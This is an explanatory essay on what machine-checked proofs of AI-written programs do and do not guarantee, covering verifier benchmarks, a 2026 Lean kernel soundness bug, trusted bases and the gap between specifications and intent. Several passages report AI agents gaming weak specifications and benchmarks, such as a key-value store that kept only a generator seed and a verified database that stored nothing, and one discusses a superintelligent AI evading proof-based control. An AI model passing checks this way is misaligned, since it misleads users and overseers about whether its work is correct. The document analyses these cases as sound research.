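Qwen3-30B, a larger model that could see the verifier's errors and make up to four attempts, solved 5.4% of the held-out problems before training and 31.1% afterwards. Tan's summary compares the 31.1% with the smaller model's 9.7%, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of model size.

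Training mostly improved the model's first attempt, and the model learned surprisingly little from the feedback about repairing failures. In a sample of 320 sequences of attempts on held-out problems, it succeeded in 90, 87 of them on the first attempt. After a failure it often submitted almost nothing. For comparison, Tan cites a result of 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, a general model from 2025, on the Dafny tasks that Bursuc and colleagues collected, including those Tan removed.

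In a separate experiment, Tan kept the model the same and organized its work better. GPT-5.3 Codex, another older model, received 26 Lean tasks that an earlier attempt had failed to solve. It solved 12 by repairing whole proofs in response to errors. A system that also divided proofs into smaller goals and revised unpromising ones solved 18, but the cost rose from about $19 to $133.

### Programs that still resist

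Pointers make proofs difficult because two of them may point to the same memory location. If *p* and *q* both point there, storing 5 through *p* also changes what the program reads through *q*, so a proof must track which pointers might overlap. Separation logic does this with a special form of "and", meaning that the two facts it joins are about separate parts of memory.

Even simple programs need long annotations for the verifier. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that adds an element to the end of a list. The function and its data type take 16 lines, and the verifier VeriFast needs another 34 lines of definitions, lemmas and hints.

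They asked language models to write such additions for 303 C functions, and VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. In a sample of failed functions, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of separation logic and the verifier, such as wrong syntax or mistakes about memory. General errors of logic were rare. Better training data and error messages could therefore improve the results, and newer models may already do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested.

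A proof about a concurrent program has to cover every order in which its steps can run, and two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The key-value stores show that agents can sometimes write such proofs. But Agarwal and colleagues' specifications leave out features a real database needs, such as adding machines while it runs and recovering from faults. Feng and colleagues' exercises include no concurrent programs and none that depend heavily on input and output.

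Large existing systems may be the hardest case. Tan took 30 tasks from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. For each, the agent had to prove several helper lemmas and then the main theorem. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 tasks by direct repair and 5 with access to Lean's search and diagnostic tools. The more elaborate system that had done best on the 26 small tasks solved only 2.

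According to slides from Lean (2026), generating verification conditions inside proof assistants, as Velvet does, has not scaled so far. Existing code is at a further disadvantage because the agent cannot redesign it to suit the proof. IDS succeeded less than half as often on the databases when it had to keep its first design.

An agent could instead write a new program to replace the old one. It would need a specification of what the old program does, including undocumented behavior that users depend on. Agarwal and colleagues are working on agents that would recover such specifications from existing systems.

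## What a machine-checked proof covers

When a coding agent succeeds, it delivers a program that perhaps nobody has read, with a proof often too long for anyone to read. A user still has reason to trust the program because a small piece of software has checked the proof. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, it doesn't matter who or what wrote them.

### The untrusted author

George Necula made this argument before AI-written code, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), for a computer that has to run a program from an untrusted source. One of his examples was the packet filter, a small program that selects which network messages to pass to an application. It runs inside the operating system, where a faulty or malicious program could overwrite almost anything.

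Necula's method has four steps:

1. The host computer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read and write.
2. The author sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish.
4. A checker on the host goes through the proof, and the host runs the program only if every step is valid.

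The third step protects the host against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives a different statement, and the old proof will usually no longer prove it. If it still does, the altered program also satisfies the policy. The host doesn't need to know the author or trust their compiler. Because the host checks the proof before running the program, the program needs no safety checks while running, and Necula's filters were faster than those made with other techniques.

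The method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Similarly, factoring 30,031 into 59 × 509 takes some work, but confirming the answer takes only one multiplication.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same argument with a language model in place of the stranger. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went much further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that people could control an AI far more intelligent than themselves by demanding proofs that it meets their requirements. People would not have to follow the proofs, because a simple checker could check them.

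The argument has four premises:

- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
- The axioms are true.
- The model matches the machine. The theorem describes a computer mathematically, and the real computer has to behave that way.
- The statement is the one wanted, which no checker can establish.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for these premises to hold. The Ethereum Foundation lists what this includes for its work on SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. (RISC-V is a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions.) The list includes the formal description of RISC-V, the tools that translate this description and the source code into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms. If someone executes a program in Lean, the list also includes Lean's runtime, the software that supports the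 program while it runs.

The trusted base does not include the agent that wrote the proof, the agent's prompts and search methods, or the lemmas it proved along the way.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

Only one part of Lean, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. The rest helps people and agents write proofs by searching for missing steps and translating the result into a basic language in which everything is explicit. The kernel checks that translation, so a bug in the search tools usually leads to a rejected proof. A bug in the kernel can be a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

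One soundness bug can affect every theorem. Lean has a statement called False, which has no valid proof. Every statement follows from False, so someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of it can also get the kernel to accept a proof that a program which always returns 0 sorts lists.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof had no missing steps and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel.

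On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

The flaw was in the checks on definitions of new data types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is "nested" because the type being defined appears inside another type, the list. The list type has a parameter, which is the kind of thing the list contains. A parameter that a definition never uses is called a phantom. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the kernel did not fully handle nested types with phantom parameters, so something could get past the type checker. The fix makes the kernel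 check the arguments it had skipped.

The Collatz conjecture is a famous open problem, so a short disproof was bound to attract scrutiny. A false proof that a database never loses data might escape scrutiny because it would only confirm what the database's users hoped.

The developers had fixed another bug six days before they fixed the Collatz bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and such programs already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted, so the developers recommend checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors with a separate tool called comparator. Comparator was safe from Hulin's bug but not from the Collatz bug.

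### A second checker

Users can also run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote. Nanoda, an independent version of the Lean kernel, did not have the Collatz bug. Anyone who ran both checkers on the disproof would have seen them disagree and known that at least one was wrong.

A second checker is a weaker defense against someone trying to deceive both. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the Collatz bug in Lean and a different bug in nanoda, which its developers have since fixed. The two programs can also share a bug. Lean's notes on a later repair describe a false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. The developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, did not have this bug.

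Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million bad proofs. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a trillion. That estimate might be reasonable for honest mistakes, but it does not hold if the author searches for a proof that exploits a bug in each checker.

A coding agent can resemble such an author without intending to deceive. It tries many things and keeps what the checker accepts, so it can succeed by exploiting a flaw in the checker. The agent that produced a database which never stored anything had found a similar flaw, but in the specification. Weak specifications are much easier to stumble upon than kernel bugs, and so far they seem to be the more common problem. But Hulin's discovery shows that AI models can help find kernel bugs too.

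Ideally, someone would prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean checker written in Lean, with proofs about parts of the kernel. The work had already uncovered one soundness bug. Kleppmann describes the proof checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified, which overstates how much of Lean's checker has been verified. Still, the kernel is probably the easiest part of the trusted base to defend, because it is small, every Lean user depends on it, and a single fix protects all of them.

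### Axioms and unfinished steps

A sound checker only guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets users treat equivalent objects as the same object, and the third lets them choose an element from any nonempty collection.

Nobody can prove these axioms without assuming something else. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. But mathematicians rely on principles of similar strength every day, and a contradiction in them would be a much bigger problem than one faulty program.

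Added axioms are a more practical worry. An author can declare almost any statement to be an axiom, and Lean will then accept it without proof. The false assertion in Waldinger's unification proof was an axiom of this kind in Snark. In Lean, most background facts are theorems proved from definitions, so a reader only has to examine the few that someone has assumed.

A proof may also contain unfinished steps. Lean users can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean will process the rest of the file and issue a warning. This is useful during development, and the typed holes in IDS serve the same purpose. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and an unfinished step appears in that list even if it is in a lemma thousands of lines away.

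Some proofs need a calculation so long that the author runs it as compiled code and accepts the result through an additional axiom. The axiom is reasonable, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and the compiler is far larger than the kernel.

How should a reader approach a proof that an AI wrote? Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends a series of questions, prompted by the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. One is whether the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

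A reader can only find out whether the code compiles by compiling it or asking someone else to, which can be hard. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he would not make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code from an unknown source could in principle delete files.

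Necula wanted a host to check a packet filter quickly before running it. An enormous proof is harder to check. The proof-checking kernel is still small, but few people have a computer that can run it on the whole proof, and everyone else has to trust those who do.

The Fermat proof is also an example of good evidence. Anthropic reports that Lean checked the finished proof and that it uses only the three standard axioms. A comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one human experts had already checked in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

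### Proofs about 123 libraries

A theorem about a program also needs a model of what the program does when it runs. If the model describes source code, users have to trust the compiler that turns the source into machine instructions, unless they use a verified compiler such as CompCert. If the theorem is instead about the machine instructions the compiler produced, a compiler error cannot undermine the proof.

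Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails.

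A fuzz test needs an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The researchers took what each test was supposed to show and turned it into a theorem:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

Writing past the end of the space reserved for some data is an example of a memory-safety error. An assertion is a condition the programmer expects to hold at a certain point, and the program stops if it doesn't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points, that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and that the work took a few weeks.

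The proofs are very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the same total and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or around 33 lines of proof per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. The lower total fits better with the other figures, because 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would need about 143 million.

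Claude also found bugs, because a program that can crash can't be proved crash-free. OpenNET reports that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

It isn't surprising that fuzzing missed them. If a program crashes only when eight particular bytes of the input have one exact value, a random input has about one chance in 18 billion billion of triggering the crash. Real fuzzers do better because they track which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the promising inputs, but they can still miss a rare case. A proof has to cover every branch of the program, however rarely an input reaches it.

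If Claude changed a library to make the proof possible, the theorem applies only to the changed version, and anyone still using the old one has no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. Outsiders can examine the assumptions as well as run the checker.

### What the model leaves out

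Keles observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things when describing software. In Anthropic's project, the proved program differs considerably from the one most people run. The first column of the table combines EconoTimes' description with details from Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026).

| In the theorem | In ordinary use |
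|---|---|
| A RISC-V processor | Usually an x86 or ARM processor |
| A small standard library called musl, built into the program | Usually a larger one called glibc, loaded when the program starts |
| One thread, so the program does one thing at a time | Often several threads |
| A modeled version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | A real operating system and varying amounts of memory |
| Inputs under 64 MB through the chosen entry points | Any input, through any function in the library |

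Many bugs are in the source code and affect every processor, so the fixes should help x86 users too. The proofs do not carry over to x86, because a compiler produces different instructions for it and glibc contains code that the RISC-V programs never ran. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library with such a proof could still give wrong answers, though OpenNET reports that Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

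Leip, of the security company Zellic, describes an attempt to prove theorems about x86 programs instead. One obstacle is the code that glibc runs before the program's own. On x86, this startup code typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl's does on RISC-V. Even the function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl's RISC-V version.

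Zellic and its partner V12 produced a Lean proof that covers runs of an x86 program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows a crash during glibc's preparations, but limits what the program may do before such a crash, such as what it may print.

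Leip lists the main assumptions. The processor must be the same model as in the test machine, Linux must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The program must be single-threaded and statically linked, with its libraries built in. A user can check some of these conditions directly, but others, such as the absence of interference, depend on everything else that happens on the computer.

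The software that supports a verified program can also be faulty. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a version of zlib that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's C++ runtime, which the proof assumes is correct. The kernel had checked the proof correctly, since the theorem does not cover the runtime, but anyone who ran the verified program would still have been exposed to the overflow.

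### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, so it can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine defined by axioms. But we can only learn by observation whether a physical computer behaves as those axioms describe. Fetzer concluded that the idea of verifying a program confuses the algorithm, which is a suitable subject for proof, with the program running on a real machine.

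A proof that an abstract machine always adds 2 and 2 correctly cannot show that a particular chip will do so when it overheats.

Fetzer was right about this, and careful advocates of proof had never claimed otherwise. Hoare wrote in 1969 that if the program, the compiler and the hardware design were all proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

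A machine-checked proof depends on assumptions about the machine, but people can name those assumptions and test them. This is much easier than testing each program separately, because thousands of programs can share one model of a processor. The formal description of RISC-V, for instance, can run as a simulator, so engineers can compare its results with those of a real chip.

There is some evidence that machine-checked proofs prevent errors in the code they cover. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in an early stage of CompCert's compilation process that had no proof at the time. In the proved middle stages, they found none of the errors that other compilers had there, even after about six years of processor time.

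They also found a mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that do not exist on the real chip. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected them. The proof was valid but relied on an incorrect model, much as Fetzer would have expected. Testing revealed the mistake, so the developers could correct it.

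The reply's weakness is that people can test only the assumptions they have thought of. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighboring rows, an effect now known as Rowhammer. In a typical model of a computer, memory changes only when a program writes to it. On an affected chip, a hostile program could alter a verified program's data without writing to that data, even though the proof had no error.

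For most software, the risk that a proof's model omits a relevant physical effect is small compared with the risk of ordinary bugs, which proofs can remove in large numbers. It is a more serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to use proofs to restrain an AI far more intelligent than its designers. Such an AI might discover physical effects that nobody had thought to include in the model.

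## How a correct proof can certify the wrong program

A certified program can be wrong even if the checker is sound, the axioms are true and the machine behaves as its model predicts, because the specification may differ from what its author wanted. This difference is the intent gap. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls it the requirement gap. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "intent gap" more broadly, for the distance between what a user means and what a program does.

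### Intended outputs and accepted outputs

For an input *a*, let I(*a*) be the set of outputs the person would accept and S(*a*) the set of outputs the specification accepts. A proof about the program *f* establishes this:

for every *a* that meets the precondition, *f*(*a*) is in S(*a*).

The person wants something else:

for every *a* they intend to use, *f*(*a*) is in I(*a*).

The proof carries over to what the person wants if two conditions hold:

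- The precondition covers every intended input.
- For every intended input *a*, S(*a*) lies inside I(*a*).

The proof is not enough if either condition fails. A program can do anything on an input outside the precondition and still satisfy the specification. And if S(*a*) contains an output *b* that the person would reject, we can change any program that satisfies the specification to return *b* on the input *a*, and it will still satisfy the specification. A particular program may be right anyway, like Leon's list-splitting function, which happens to avoid the mistakes its specification allows, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

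*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts only intended outputs (S lies inside I) and complete if it accepts all of them (I lies inside S). One of its examples is complete but not sound because, for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, it accepts −1 as well as the intended answer, 1. Lahiri uses the two terms the other way round, so it is safer to call a specification weak if it accepts too much and strict if it rejects outputs the person would accept.

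If a specification is merely stricter than necessary, a program proved to meet it will still give acceptable answers. Someone who wants any prime larger than *a* can ask for the smallest one and still get what they need, though the program may be slower or harder to prove correct.

The two conditions can fail in several ways, and a specification may also be impossible to satisfy:

| Failure | Example | Effect on the proof |
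|---|---|---|
| The output condition is too weak | Sorting requires only that the output is in order | Easier |
| The precondition is too narrow | A search program covers only lists without repeats, but the user's lists have some | Easier |
| The precondition is impossible to meet | The input list must be empty and have a first element | Trivial |
| The output condition is impossible to satisfy | The program must return a name's position even if the name is not in the list | No proof exists |
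| Nobody stated a requirement | A payment program may charge the same bill twice | Usually easier |

People can easily write an impossible precondition by mistake. Suppose a search program needs a list of numbers in strictly increasing order. Someone writes "for all positions *i* and *j*, the number at *i* is less than the number at *j*" and forgets to add that *i* comes before *j*. When *i* and *j* are the same position, this requires a number to be less than itself, so only the empty list qualifies. If another condition excludes the empty list, no input meets the precondition, and every program satisfies the specification, including one that never stops.

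A specification can also be precise but describe the wrong task. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person wants to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A program proved correct for one reading is wrong for a person who meant the other.

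### Sorting a list, one condition at a time

A specification can go through several plausible versions before it is right. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers. Given 2, 1, 1, it must return 1, 1, 2.

| Conditions on the output | Wrong output accepted for 2, 1, 1 | A program that satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| It is in order | The empty list | Always return the empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 | Return the right number of zeros |
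| It is in order, as long as the input, and has the same set of elements | 1, 2, 2 | Sort the distinct elements, then repeat the last one until the length is right |
| It is in order and a rearrangement of the input | None | Any correct sorting program |

Each program in the table satisfies its conditions for every list, so each could come with a valid proof.

The third version has the same flaw as the specification of Leon's list-splitting function, since the lists 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2 have the same set of elements, {1, 2}. A rearrangement must contain each element exactly as often as the input does. This requirement implies the conditions on the length and the set of elements, so they become unnecessary.

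The last version allows only one output for each input, so no wrong program can satisfy it. An ordered rearrangement must start with the smallest number in the input. If we remove one copy of that number from both lists, the rest of the output must be an ordered rearrangement of the rest of the input, so it must start with the smallest remaining number, and so on to the end.

This reasoning depends on equal numbers being interchangeable. If a bank sorts transactions by date, a deposit and a withdrawal may have the same date, and swapping them can make the account look overdrawn. The bank probably wants transactions from the same day to stay in their original order, but the specification, though right for numbers, doesn't require this.

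Experts miss such mistakes too. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4, an old model, wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element.

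### Speed, side effects and leaks

Even the best version of the sorting specification only concerns the output. A program could satisfy it by trying every rearrangement until it finds one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so a computer that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. The specification also sets no limit on memory. A program written in an ordinary language such as C could overwrite the original list or send a copy to a stranger, unless the theorem excludes such side effects.

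A program can leak information through its running time. Suppose the specification says that a program must return "true" exactly when a typed password matches the stored one. The program can meet this specification by comparing the passwords letter by letter and stopping at the first difference, but it then takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right. Someone who could measure this precisely would need at most 208 guesses, 26 for each letter, to find a password of eight lower-case letters, instead of up to 209 billion without the leak.

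To cover such requirements, I and S must contain whole runs of the program, including their duration, memory use and effects on other data. The two conditions stay the same, but the specification becomes longer and the model of the machine more detailed.

*The engine knew the row numbers*, a blog post by Foma (2026), describes GenDB-V, a Cornell project in which AI agents wrote database engines that the system then formally verified. Engines built for particular queries ran 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading databases. According to Foma, some of the code was fast because it exploited the way the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows. The proof guaranteed correct answers on every database, but it did not cover speed.

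### Why weak specifications survive

Weakening a specification never makes it harder to satisfy. If every output in S(*a*) also belongs to a larger set S′(*a*), any proof that a program satisfies S also shows that it satisfies S′. The weaker specification may also allow many new programs and proofs, some of them very short. For example, without the condition that the remainder is smaller than the divisor, a division program can always return quotient 0 and remainder *n*.

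An impossible output condition has the opposite effect. If S(*a*) is empty for even one allowed input *a*, no program satisfies the specification, and a sound checker will reject every attempted proof. Krentsel and colleagues mention a strict time limit that may conflict with a requirement to encrypt every request. If the specification includes both and encryption takes longer than the limit, no proof can be completed, and somebody will have to look for the reason.

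So impossible output conditions tend to make the proof fail, but weak ones don't. A proof can also fail when the specification is fine but the prover isn't good enough. Contradictory preconditions don't make the proof fail, because the proof assumes them and the contradiction makes it trivial.

When a proof fails, a natural response is to weaken the specification by dropping a condition on the output or adding one to the precondition, which can make this problem worse. Sometimes the change is right, as when the division program needs a positive divisor, but the checker also accepts unjustified changes.

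Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI writes both the specifications and the code, and its users keep only the programs with a finished proof. Out of 100 specifications, 80 are right, 10 are weak and 10 are impossible to satisfy. The AI finishes 30% of the proofs for the right specifications (24) and 90% for the weak ones (9), which are easier. As a result, 27% of the certified programs have weak specifications, although only 10% of the original specifications were weak. Even if the AI could prove everything provable, the share would be 11%, because 10 of the 90 certified programs would have weak specifications.

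Training can strengthen the effect. If it rewards finished proofs, an AI that also writes the specification can get the reward by writing a weaker one. Setting the specification in advance, as IDS does, only partly solves the problem, because Tan's small model exploited weak specifications that it had not written.

### The database that stopped storing data

Sometimes a specification omits a requirement because it is too obvious for anyone to think of. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents Jitskit, a system in which AI writes a key-value store tailored to a particular workload. During this work, an AI optimizer made a store about six times as fast by having it stop storing the data.

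Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Jitskit, explain how the trick worked. The benchmark filled the store with values from a generator, which computes a long sequence from a single starting number called the seed. The optimized store kept only the seed and recomputed each value when the benchmark read it. It returned the right value every time and passed every correctness test.

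The written requirements did not state that the store had to keep whatever values its users supplied, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to include this. They think a human expert would probably have rejected the design regardless of its score, because everyone in the field knows what a store is for.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the story spread after Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, told it at a conference. The store had passed tests but had no formal proof, so the story is not an example of formal proof failing.

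A proof would have prevented the trick if the specification had required that, after a user stores any value *v* under a name, reading that name returns *v* until someone changes it. The optimized store would fail this requirement for almost every *v* that the generator did not produce, so it could not have been proved correct. A proof that covered only the benchmark's values would have allowed the trick. In the IDS experiment, the agent that wrote a database with no stored data had a valid proof because its specification did not require reads to return what was stored.

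### The argument that no proof can close the gap

A proof cannot show that a specification S matches what a person wants, because a proof can only connect one formal statement to another, and what a person wants is not a formal statement. We could write a formal description of the person's intention, T, and prove that S and T accept the same outputs. But T is itself a specification, so we would then have to ask whether T matches the intention.

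This objection is older than AI-written code. A 1977 version of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asked someone proposing a precise definition of logical correctness how they intended to show that it was the same as his own vague intuition.

Researchers who automate the translation of English into logic face the same difficulty. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* defines a correct translation as one that accepts exactly the outputs the user intends, and notes that no program can check this because only the user knows which outputs those are. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) relies on an intuitive notion of "faithful" and measures success against reference specifications, which are useful but which someone has to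 get right.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that a program that learns to predict what the user would accept can agree with every past judgment and still be wrong about a new case. They also point out that intentions change as people see what a program does. For example, a manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one out. In such a case, no complete set I existed for the specification to match when it was written.

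In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification would never be as important to programming as proof is to mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and use the result, but nobody wants to read a long proof about a program. They also argued that verification is hard to justify because real programs have complicated specifications and constantly change.

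Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, was grateful for their paper. He wrote in a letter to the editor that it had explained why he should not look for the development of correctness proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote a letter to the editor. Commenting on it later, he praised some of the paper's observations but disagreed with its conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing the most naive supporters of verification.

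Machine checking has since weakened the argument about readers, because a kernel can check a proof that nobody wants to read. The argument about specifications has held up better, because no kernel can determine whether a complicated specification is the right one. People still have to read and discuss it.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, prepared for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked what would have followed if the American missile warning system of 1960 had been proved correct. That system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack, as Ladkin (1996) recounts in *Limiting Program Verification*. If the specification had required an alarm whenever the radar detected a large echo from beyond the horizon, a program could have satisfied it and still raised the alarm at moonrise. The mistake would have been in the designers' model of the world,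 which left out the moon.

Smith's point holds even if the computer works flawlessly, whereas Fetzer's concerned whether a computer behaves like its mathematical model. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proofs that programs meet their requirements would prevent few of those accidents, though they could prevent many ordinary bugs and security holes.

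The regress stops when the intention is itself formal. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last 8 bits of the result. If this is all anyone wants, the specification can state exactly what the output must be for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs. For 200 and 100 it must be 44, because the sum is 300 and the circuit discards 256. But if someone also cares about power consumption or what the circuit does when it is hot, the specification needs more conditions, and they may be wrong.

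A person who checks a specification against many examples still has good reason to trust it, just as engineers have good reason to trust a well-tested model of a processor. But as Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, whether a specification serves its purpose depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language is unlikely to settle the question.

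### Translation and the halting problem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that even precise mathematical texts can be hard to translate, so the difficulty is not limited to unwritten intentions.

Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is easy, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, neither *n* nor *r* exists. A faithful translator has to notice this and refuse to translate the remark.

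No algorithm can do so for every such equation. Mathematicians have shown that one can turn the question of whether a program halts into whether a polynomial equation has a solution. In the hard cases, the number *n* exists exactly if a certain program runs forever on at least one input. Even if we had a device that solved the halting problem and used it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, we would never finish if the program halted on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works either, provided the equations may have at least nine unknowns besides *n*.

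They then add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of *n*. Each layer makes the question harder, without limit. This is what they mean by claiming that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

An AI that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it may give a wrong answer instead of refusing. For example, the equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so the number in the textbook's definition does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the proof that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, a true theorem about a number that the textbook never defined.

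Program specifications can have the same problem. In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0 by convention. So if a specification defines an average as the sum divided by the number of elements, it requires the answer 0 for an empty list, even if nobody intended that.

Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in its statement and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof as it stands, not that the proof is wrong. As Lorica points out, if the final theorem in Lean is the intended one, it is true however it was proved.

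In certified code, a mistranslated statement is much more serious than a mistranslated proof, because users need the final theorem to be right and don't usually care whether its proof follows someone's written argument. In 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at it and could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AIs.

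The theorem has less practical force than its slogan suggests, because it concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, including texts built to encode unsolvable problems. It implies nothing about how often an AI will mistranslate a request to sort a list. A translator can also ask the author, or add "provided that such a number exists" and leave the proof of existence as a separate task. Human translators would need to do the same, since they have no known method for deciding these questions either.

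### When the specification is easier to trust than the code

Defenders of verification can accept that no proof guarantees that a specification captures what people want, and still think verification helps. Someone has to judge whether the software does what people want, and a proof lets them do this by reading the specification instead of the code. This is easier if the specification is shorter, clearer and changes less often.

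Data compression is a good case. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. Its central requirement fits on one line:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every *x*.

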